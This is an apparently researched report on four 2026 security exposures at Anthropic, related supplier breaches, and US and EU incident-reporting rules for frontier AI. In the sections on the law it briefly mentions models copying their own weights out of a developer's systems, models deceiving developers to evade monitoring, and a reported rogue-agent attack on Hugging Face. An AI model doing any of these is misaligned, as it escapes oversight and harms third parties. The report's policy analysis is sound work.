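Anthropic chose what to withhold from METR's assessment, but on four occasions in 2026 it lost control of confidential information or of access to a restricted model. Two of these incidents began with Anthropic's own mistakes and two with suppliers. None is known to have exposed model weights.

| Exposure | Cause | What outsiders could reach | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
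| Mythos draft, March | Website files that were public by default | Nearly 3,000 unpublished files | Until March 26, from an unknown date |
| Claude Code source, March | A debugging file in a public release | About 1,900 source files | Probably about a day, but copies spread |
| Mythos Preview, April | A contractor's access and a supplier's environment | Use of a restricted model | Reportedly about two weeks or more |
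| Cathedral intrusion, October | Flaws in third-party business software | Some sales, personnel and IT systems | Unclear, but Anthropic says it cut off access "the same day" |

### The Mythos draft

Anthropic stored material for its blog in a content management system, the software that holds a website's text, images and downloads. The system gave each file a web address that anyone could open unless staff changed a setting to make the file private, according to Techzine. Nearly 3,000 unpublished files were open to the public and searchable.

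Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge found the files. After reviewing them, *Fortune* alerted Anthropic on March 26, and the company then closed public access. *Fortune* first reported the story that same day, in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026).

One file was a draft announcement of a new model, Claude Mythos. In the draft, Anthropic placed Mythos in a new tier above Opus and said it believed the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks, according to Fortune (2026). Other files described an invitation-only summit in Europe for chief executives, part of Anthropic's effort to sell its models to large companies. After the leak, Anthropic confirmed that some customers were already testing Mythos and called it "the most capable we've built to date".

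Anthropic blamed human error in the system's configuration and described the files as early drafts of possible blog content. The system published files unless someone intervened, so a forgotten step could leak them. A private default would have reduced that risk, because forgetting a step would only have delayed publication.

The default also makes it hard to say how long the exposure lasted. Some files could have been open since an employee uploaded them, and people other than the two researchers may have found them.

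The draft lost most of its value when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 12 days after the *Fortune* story. A competitor that first heard of the model from the story gained less than two weeks' notice. The summit plans could have helped a fraudster write a convincing invitation to a chief executive, but there is no public evidence that anyone used them this way.

Fortune (2026) later reported that the draft gave the model's two internal names, Mythos and Capybara. RAND recommends project codenames from ISL3 upwards, but they would not have limited the damage here because the draft also described the model.

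### Claude Code's source code

Five days after the Mythos story, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its AI coding assistant. Customers can install the program from npm, a public registry of software packages. Before releasing a program this way, a company usually runs the code through a bundler, which packs it together and makes it hard to read. A source map translates the bundled code back into the original, which helps the company's engineers find errors. Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included a source map.

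The map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that contained the full source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). If so, the leak required two mistakes. Someone included the map in the release, and the archive was open to people outside the company.

Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, discovered the map on March 31 and announced it on X. His post drew millions of views, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's *Inside Claude Code* dates the faulty release to March 30, so the package was probably available for about a day. The Hacker News (2026) counted more than 512,000 lines of code.

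Anthropic quickly withdrew the package, but users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, had already made more than 40,000 copies.

Anthropic then tried to remove the copies through copyright takedown requests. TechCrunch reported in April that the requests also took down legitimate copies of a Claude Code repository that Anthropic had deliberately made public. The company said this was accidental and withdrew most of the requests. Even accurate requests could not have made the leaked code secret again, because people had already downloaded and studied it.

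The company called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". It said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved and that it was introducing measures to prevent a repeat. The distinction is fair because nobody had broken into Anthropic's systems, but it makes little difference to a competitor, who could read the code either way.

Outside developers who examined earlier versions of Claude Code found that a similar source map had already exposed its source code in February 2025, according to BeyondMachines. If they were right, Anthropic had more than a year to add an automatic check that blocks any release containing a source map.

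The code revealed pre-release information about possible future features, including Kairos and autoDream. It also showed how Anthropic's engineers had built a working coding agent around a language model, and competitors could apply some of those techniques to their own models. Copyright restricts copying the code but does not protect the ideas behind it.

The code included a secrecy feature called Undercover Mode. Anthropic's employees sometimes use Claude Code to work on open-source projects, where anyone can read the results, and the feature was supposed to stop the model from mentioning internal codenames there.

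The damage was limited because customers already had the bundled version of the program, and a determined competitor could have worked out parts of it without the leak. The source code also does not contain the model's weights, since Claude Code runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to a model on a server.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave access to only about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. It wanted them to use the model's hacking ability to find and fix flaws in their own software before a wider release. A handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

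One member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic and already had some access. The group then guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices. Hackers had obtained that information from Mercor, a start-up that helps AI companies train their models.

Knowing a model's location should not be enough to use it. On Bloomberg's account, the contractor apparently had access to more than the work required, which compartmentalisation is meant to prevent. The information from Mercor made the model easier to find. Details that seem harmless by themselves, such as how a company names or arranges its systems, can be useful to someone who already has a login.

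Bloomberg reported that the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks. But the group had used the model continuously and still had access when the story appeared about two weeks later.

Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a supplier's environment. It also told TechCrunch that it had found no evidence of any effect on its own systems. This finding was interim and did not establish how many people had used the model or why nobody had stopped them earlier.

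The reference to "a report" suggests that Anthropic may have learned of the access from journalists. A developer can normally log requests to a model and check the accounts that made them against a list of approved users. That check should have been manageable with only about 40 approved companies, although users who shared a supplier's account would have been harder to spot.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told *Fortune* that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access, as it does for research methods. If each of 2,000 people had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing access, the chance that at least one would is about 86%.

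Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access to the model. The Discord group's success is weak evidence for that, because one of its members was a contractor, and an outsider would first have to find one. A state could find one, though, and RAND's experts thought bribery would probably work for a state.

Unauthorised use is less serious than weight theft because Anthropic could end it by closing an account or moving the model, but it could not take back a stolen copy of the weights.

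### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, a months-old security start-up called Cathedral told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Former members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had founded Cathedral to sell AI security tools to government and business. The *Washington Post* reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report and published the story on October 26.

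The agents exploited flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for sales and administration. The exposed data included meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and conversations about advanced AI models on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, summarises the *Post*'s findings.

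Business programs like these are useful because they connect to other company systems. A sales tool may need to read a customer database, and a meeting assistant may need to read calendars. An intruder who takes control of such a program can often access whatever the program can.

Cathedral said that its agents found a way in within 12 hours. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* notes that the 12 hours cover only the successful phase. Twelve hours is still fast, and an attacker who started with the business software could have skipped the failed attempts.

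Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. Those systems held basic user account records and business contact details for some customers and partners. Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached model weights, the code of its AI systems, or customers' conversations with Claude.

Anthropic closed the route and told federal officials. It also disabled the affected programs until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. Cathedral said it had also told the suppliers, but it did not name them publicly, for security reasons.

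#### Severity

Cathedral wrote in its draft that weaknesses in ordinary business software were enough to endanger the most advanced organisations, and called its findings a wake-up call for American companies. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security.

Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the report for the *Post* and thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. He said that connecting outside applications to company systems creates risks everywhere, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Stamos had no part in the test, though Cognition sells coding tools that compete with Claude Code.

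Both companies had commercial reasons for their positions. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack and had raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first step in selling shares to the public, on the day the *Post*'s story appeared.

Politics may also have affected the report's reception. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration told the *Post* that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. The administration was working with Cathedral, and three federal agencies had recently hired it. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had put Anthropic on a list barring it from federal systems after the company refused to allow its technology to be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. These interests are a reason to discount the strongest language on both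 sides, but the two companies agree that Cathedral got in.

The most important disagreement is about the Slack conversations on advanced models. Anthropic's list of what Cathedral did not reach leaves out research discussions. If the conversations described training methods, the intrusion exposed algorithmic insights, as the 2023 theft from OpenAI's staff forum did, but the loss was much smaller if they were about schedules or sales. The published accounts don't contain enough detail to determine what the conversations covered.

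#### Detection

Anthropic said its monitoring had "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us" (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The company also said it had shut off Cathedral's access the same day and had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

This is better than Google did in the Ding case, where it missed the copying for 19 months. But "some" implies that Anthropic's monitoring missed the rest, and it's unclear whether the statement means the day of the alert or the day of Cathedral's report. Even with a quick response, a thief might have finished before anyone cut off access, because AI agents can read a large number of messages in a few hours.

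#### The bug bounty rules

A bug bounty programme pays outside researchers who find and report security flaws. Anthropic says it runs a private one and also has a public policy for reporting vulnerabilities. These programmes give researchers permission to run tests that might otherwise be illegal, provided they follow the rules.

Cathedral said it had worked within Anthropic's programme and accessed only the absolute minimum of data, in line with best practice for security research. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking some of the rules and not fully explaining what it had done inside the company's systems.

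The accusation about reporting matters most for security. After an intrusion, a company has to work out what the intruder read and copied, and whether they left a way back in. An honest researcher can save the company much of that work by handing over a full record. If the record is incomplete, the company has to investigate the researcher's intrusion as it would a criminal's.

Anthropic can invite researchers to attack its own systems, but it generally can't authorise attacks on a supplier's software, which may also hold other customers' data. A programme that excluded supplier software would avoid that problem, but it would discourage honest researchers from testing a route that real attackers use. One solution is for a developer to require its suppliers by contract to accept such tests.

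Cathedral wanted to draw attention to the security problems of leading AI developers, according to people who spoke to the *Post*, so publication was probably part of its purpose. Researchers often publish flaws after the owner has fixed them, and Cathedral reduced the risk of helping criminals by not naming the suppliers. Anthropic objected to Cathedral's conduct and claims but did not deny that the flaws were real.

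### What the exposures imply about weights

All four exposures had ordinary causes, and none required the resources of a state. A wrong setting exposed the blog files, and a packaging mistake released Claude Code's source code. The Discord group got in through a supplier's environment, and Cathedral used flaws in suppliers' software.

The four exposures are weak evidence about the security of Anthropic's weights. A company that is careless with its blog may still protect its most valuable servers well, since different people run them under different rules. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard is aimed at weight theft, so an exposed blog draft does not by itself breach it. Cathedral's failure to break directly into Anthropic's software is mildly reassuring, but it tried for only a few days, far less than the year that RAND allows for a standard state operation.

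The small mistakes matter more if Anthropic's safeguards for model weights also depend on one person remembering one step. RAND recommends approval by a second person and independent layers of defence so that a single error cannot expose a model. The Claude Code release evidently had no effective check of that kind. No public information shows whether the weights are better protected against similar mistakes, though Anthropic has good reason to take more care with them because losing them would do more harm.

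Business information can also help an attacker steal the weights, even if the weights themselves are well protected. Salary records could identify employees who might accept a bribe, and meeting transcripts could reveal who manages an important server. Such an attack is realistic, since in the Mythos case information stolen from Mercor helped the Discord group find a restricted model at Anthropic.

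Ifeng reported that an Anthropic employee who resigned publicly in September had criticised the company for relying on conventional business software. Anthropic could build its own sales and personnel tools, but they would be expensive and would have flaws too, with fewer outsiders looking for them. The company would probably gain more by limiting what each program can read and by keeping research discussions out of systems that connect to sales software.

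### Supplier breaches elsewhere

Other AI developers have also lost information through suppliers. In November 2025, an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to analyse activity on its website for developers. The data included the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some customers who built products with OpenAI's models. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said the breach did not expose conversations, passwords or payment details.

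The Mixpanel attacker took information similar to the contact and account records that Cathedral reached at Anthropic, but took it from a supplier to which OpenAI had given it, without entering OpenAI's own systems. Cathedral used suppliers' software to get inside Anthropic, and that access could have led to more sensitive material. Cathedral reported what it had found, while the Mixpanel attacker kept the data.

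An attack on a shared supplier can expose the secrets of several developers, however good their own security is. The 2026 breach at Mercor potentially affected several developers in this way. Mercor recruits experts to write and grade AI training material, so its files can reveal what its customers are trying to teach their models and how. The company linked the attack to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that attackers had tampered with. *Wired* reported that Meta then paused its work with Mercor.

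OpenAI's breach through TanStack in May 2026 also came through open-source software. Ifeng also mentions hackers who used Claude to help break into OpenAI in September and then warned that the industry was unprepared.

Counting known incidents is a poor way to rank developers. Anthropic's two accidental publications were publicly accessible, so the company could not have kept them secret. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI left nothing in public view and stayed secret for over a year. The public learned of all four of Anthropic's exposures from researchers or journalists, and a company they watch less closely may have similar unreported problems.

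Cathedral's test has the same limitation, because it produced a result for Anthropic but no comparable one for its competitors. The flawed software had other customers, who may have been just as exposed until the suppliers fixed it.

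## What laws and agreements require developers to report

Several governments had passed laws requiring AI developers to report certain incidents by the time of Anthropic's four exposures in 2026, but none of the exposures came to light through an official report. Under most of these laws, whether a developer must report an incident depends on the harm it causes rather than on what was stolen, so a developer can lose a valuable secret without having to tell anyone.

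Four sets of rules matter most. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. In the European Union, a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details of the AI Act. A US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule on cyber incidents covers public companies in every industry.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code | US: securities rule |
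|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) | December 2023 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of frontier models, with most duties on those with revenue above $500 million | Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Companies that file reports with the SEC, mainly listed ones |
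| What counts | Mainly incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic damage | Broadly the same as in California | Serious harm and, under the Code, serious security breaches | Any cyber incident important to investors |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office | The SEC, in a public filing |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 4 business days after the company finds the incident material |
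| Does the public learn of it? | Only through anonymised annual totals | The report goes to the state | Not normally | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No fixed amount |

### California's definition of an incident

AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces the full text of the Act. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It has to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

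- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

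A developer therefore does not have to report the theft of weights to California unless the theft leads to death, injury or catastrophic damage, even if the stolen model is the most capable in the world. Even then, the developer would have to know that the theft caused the harm, and a state that used a stolen model for espionage would have every reason to hide the connection.

The 24-hour deadline doesn't close this gap. It applies when a critical safety incident could soon kill or badly hurt someone, but a theft that has not yet hurt anyone doesn't count as one, even if the thief is dangerous. On a literal reading, the deadline applies to a theft only if someone has already been hurt and others are in danger, or if the incident qualifies for another reason, such as deception by the model.

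The Act's whistleblower provisions use a broader definition, under which weight theft also counts if it causes property damage or loss. That definition helps determine which employees the provisions protect, but it does not add to what a developer must report.

All frontier developers must report incidents, but the fines apply only to large ones, which the Act defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above that threshold and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion.

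Another SB 53 requirement may affect security more. Large developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. They also must not make materially false statements about following it. If a thief exploited the absence of a protection that a company had promised, the state could fine the company for breaking that promise, even though the company did not have to report the theft.

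SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The advocacy group was arguing against using SB 53 as a national model, but its description of the Act is accurate. Developers send the state summaries of the risks from their internal models, normally every three months, but the Act does not require anyone to inspect their security.

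### New York's shorter deadline

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and agreed amendments to it in March 2026. The final version is closer to California's SB 53 and shares some of its key definitions, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The most obvious remaining difference is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

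The amendments appear to have weakened the law on weight theft. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original version listed unauthorised access to model weights as an example of a safety incident. The developer would have had to report an event that suggested the model could cause critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The amended Act apparently follows California in requiring a report only if the access results in death or bodily injury.

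The start of the 72 hours also changed. Originally, the period began when the developer learned of the incident or had enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Under the agreement in Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it begins once the developer has determined that a critical safety incident has occurred. A slow or cautious investigation can therefore postpone the deadline. At OpenAI in 2026, almost two months passed between the first warning signs and the company's discovery of what its agents had done.

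The amendments also changed the test for which companies have the heaviest duties from computing power to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* gives the threshold as $500 million a year, the same as in California. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

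Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A draft federal bill from September would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). SB 53 and the RAISE Act already allow state officials to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of their own.

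### Europe's five-day deadline for stolen weights

The EU AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. They must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

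Like SB 53, the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which include death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; and violations of fundamental rights. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* goes further than the Act. Independent experts drafted its security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), and developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act.

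The Code sets a deadline for each kind of incident:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to people, rights, property or the environment.

The five-day deadline also covers self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. The five days start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start the deadline, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains for critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete, but the developer must update it at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

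A developer that had signed the Code would have a weak argument that a theft with no known victim falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, whatever the Code lists. The Code's separate deadline for breaches would have little purpose if a breach counted only after causing some other harm on the list. However, Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* includes the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

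OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the security chapter. Meta refused to sign but still has to follow the Act, which requires reporting "without undue delay", a less definite deadline than the Code's five days. It is also unclear whether the reporting rules cover models that a developer keeps for internal use, because the Act mainly covers models that reach the EU market.

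The Code also has the most detailed security requirements of the four sets of rules. Signatories have to name the kinds of attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. For unreleased models, they should encrypt the weights, keep a register of every place they store them, and get an alert if someone copies them to an unmanaged device. Staff with access to the weights need background checks, and independent outsiders should review the defences. Many of these measures resemble RAND's, but the Code does not require developers to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

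### The securities rule

The SEC requires a company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must make that determination without unreasonable delay. The disclosure, filed under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company, according to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*.

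This rule covers any information an intruder takes, whether weights, a training method or a product plan, if the loss matters to investors. Whether it does depends partly on the size of the company. The theft of a leading model could threaten most of Anthropic's business, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, might consider a similar loss minor compared with its advertising revenue.

The US Attorney General can delay a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety. A company also doesn't have to give technical details that would hamper its response. The SEC does not have a fixed fine for late reports, but it can penalise misleading ones. In 2024, it fined Unisys, an IT company, $4 million for telling investors that cyberattacks were a hypothetical risk when Unisys knew it had suffered two intrusions.

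The SEC may abolish Item 1.05. Financial trade associations urged it to do so in April 2026, arguing in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) that older disclosure requirements were adequate. Companies were still filing under the rule that summer.

#### Anthropic's planned listing

A company must file reports under the incident rule once the SEC declares its registration statement effective, normally just before its shares start trading. Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, and it published the full filing in October. Neither step brought it under the rule, and it was still amending the filing in November.

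Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risks (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Anthropic warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, a risk that bears directly on security (Associated Press, *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI*, 2026). It also told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

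Such warnings partly protect Anthropic, because investors who have read about a risk will find it harder to claim that the company misled them. But investors can still sue if a registration statement leaves out a material fact, and the Unisys case showed that a company cannot describe something as a possibility when it has already happened. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to be accurate about past security failures even before the incident rule applied to it.

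### Four sample incidents

The differences between the rules are easiest to see with simplified versions of incidents that have happened or could happen. Suppose that a developer large enough for every rule, which has signed the EU Code and listed its shares in New York, suffers each of these:

- A hacker reads a staff forum where researchers discuss training methods, but takes no weights or customer data.
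- A wrong setting makes a draft announcement of a new model public.
- Outsiders use an unreleased model for two weeks through a contractor's account, without attacking anyone.
- An intruder copies a complete weights file, and nobody knows of any victim.

| Incident | California | New York (from 2027) | EU | US securities rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked staff forum | No | No | Probably not | Yes, if material |
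| Leaked draft | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Use of an unreleased model | No | No | Unclear | Only if material |
| Copied weights | No | Apparently not | Yes, within 5 days | Very probably |

The hacked forum is the largest gap in the reporting requirements, because the AI laws have no category for stolen research. The Code's deadline for serious breaches might apply if the intrusion affected the model itself, but it would be hard to argue that hacking a discussion forum did so. The securities rule is more likely to apply, because the theft of an important training method could matter a great deal to investors. It would not have covered the actual forum breach at OpenAI in 2023, when the company was private and the rule had not yet taken effect.

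The leaked draft is the least important omission. The SEC has said that accidental exposure can count as a cyber incident, but revealing a model two weeks early would rarely be material. A report would also add little, since the public can already read the draft.

SB 53 covers "unauthorized access to" a model's weights, but someone who sends questions to an unreleased model sees only its answers. Even if a court read the phrase more broadly, the law requires that the access cause death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. In Europe, the outcome would depend on whether the AI Office considered the episode a serious breach. The case would be stronger if the developer had restricted the model because of its hacking ability.

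The deadlines for reporting the copied weights can be months apart. Suppose the developer discovers the theft on Monday, March 1, 2027. It must report to the AI Office by March 6. If it decides on March 10 that the theft is material, it must tell investors by March 16. It doesn't have to report the theft alone to California or New York. If it learns on September 1 that someone used the stolen model to injure a person, it would have to report to New York by September 4 and to California by September 16, more than six months after the theft.

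Older laws may also require a developer to report a leak of personal data. In the EU, companies generally have 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator about a breach that puts people at risk. California's rules can therefore give a company more freedom not to disclose the theft of a frontier model than EU rules give it when a customer list is stolen.

### The attack that California's law did not cover

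California said the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The attack physically injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The law's clause on deception came closest to applying, but it would have required evidence that the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

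An earlier bill, SB 1047, might have covered more. It would have required a report within 72 hours if theft of weights or a model's unrequested behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that choosing the narrower one had been a mistake. His record gives him an interest in that conclusion, but the comparison is fair on this point because SB 1047's definition required only an increased risk of harm, not harm that had already occurred.

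In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI proposed covering conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

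That would extend the law to the Hugging Face attack, but not to most of the losses a developer suffers itself. The agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems would not qualify without an outside victim. A hacker's theft of research or weights would not qualify either, because the proposal concerns the conduct of models. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, which might prevent some of these losses but would not require developers to report them.

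OpenAI has since called for clear national incident-reporting rules. A single federal definition would be easier for developers to follow than several state ones, but it could replace a stronger state law with a weaker rule.

California was able to sue OpenAI without a reporting violation. In its November lawsuit, the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security and alleged that OpenAI had misled the public about how unsafe its products were, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). A lawsuit can uncover far more than a short incident report. But the attorney general began investigating after the attack had become public, and the state would have no such prompt to investigate a theft that stayed secret.

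*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, concludes that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The report supports SB 53's basic approach, in which companies choose their own safeguards and public bodies check them. A definition that excludes most known incidents undermines that approach, because officials can only check what they hear about.

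### Voluntary agreements

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have also signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. The group announced the agreement in March 2025. It could help with incidents that the laws miss. For example, a developer whose staff forum had been hacked could tell its competitors how the intruder got in without revealing what the intruder read.

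The agreement is between companies, so it gives governments and the public no right to the warnings. It also depends on each developer trusting its competitors with evidence of its own failures. A company would find it easier to share details of an attacker's fake accounts than to admit that an employee had left with its best training method. There is no public record of the warnings, so outsiders cannot tell which kind members exchange.

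Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, announced on November 9, 2026. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines.

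The Call sets no deadline, so a signatory that waits six months to report has not clearly broken its promise. The Call may still be useful if governments set up a channel for the alerts, because a company will report faster when it already knows whom to contact. But its membership leaves a serious gap. An alert about an attack on a supplier shared by OpenAI and Google could reach one company and not the other, unless someone also passes it through the Frontier Model Forum.

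Individual companies have also made promises, and these vary. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (November 2025) compared what developers said about their own procedures. OpenAI described formal response plans, with staff on call and thresholds for escalating an incident. The institute found no information about a serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind, though the company's safety framework discussed notifying governments about dangerous models. Despite OpenAI's plans, its staff missed the significance of the warnings in June and July 2026, so a written procedure is limited evidence of a good response.

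### Confidential or public reports

California exempts incident reports from public records requests. Legislators justified the exemption in the Act by finding that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Releasing a report is dangerous while the flaw it describes remains unfixed.

Confidentiality may also encourage candour, because under several of these rules the company itself decides whether an incident qualifies, and a company that expects bad publicity has a reason to interpret the definition narrowly. Companies may also fear that a report will be taken as an admission of wrongdoing, and the European Commission has tried to reduce that fear by stating that reporting a serious incident is not one, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

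Early reports are often wrong, too. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to the SEC's rule, describes a report that River Financial Corp filed in June 2026 and amended three times over the next five weeks. A regulator can handle a series of corrections more easily than the public, who may remember only the first version.

Confidential reports do little for accountability. Voters won't know to object if an agency ignores evidence of careless security, customers won't know to move to a safer supplier, and investors won't know to ask why the company broke its promises. Other developers may not benefit either. SB 53 lets officials share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't mention competitors that the same attacker might target next.

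Experience with the securities rule gives some reason to think that companies can tolerate publicity. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed cyber incidents on Form 8-K since April 2024. Fifteen used the mandatory category for material incidents, and 26 used a voluntary one. Their reports were more detailed than those filed just after the rule took effect. However, the count leaves out companies that decided an incident was immaterial and did not disclose it. Some companies may also have chosen the voluntary category because it makes an incident look less serious.

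A regulator could get most of the benefits of both approaches by requiring a confidential report within days and a public account once the developer has closed the route. The public account may omit details that would still help an attacker. OpenAI's disclosures in July and August 2026 followed a similar pattern, but only after Hugging Face had gone public, so regulators could not count on every company to do the same voluntarily.

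### How many incidents regulators have received

As of early December 2026, no regulator had published a count of incidents reported under the AI laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual summary by January 1, 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the due date but no completed report.

The summary must be anonymous and must not reveal trade secrets or endanger a developer's cybersecurity. So few companies train models above California's threshold that even a short description might identify one, which gives officials a reason to publish little more than a number. A total of zero would be hard to interpret, because California could truthfully report it for a year that included the attack on Hugging Face and all four exposures at Anthropic.

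## Anthropic's security promises and the evidence for them

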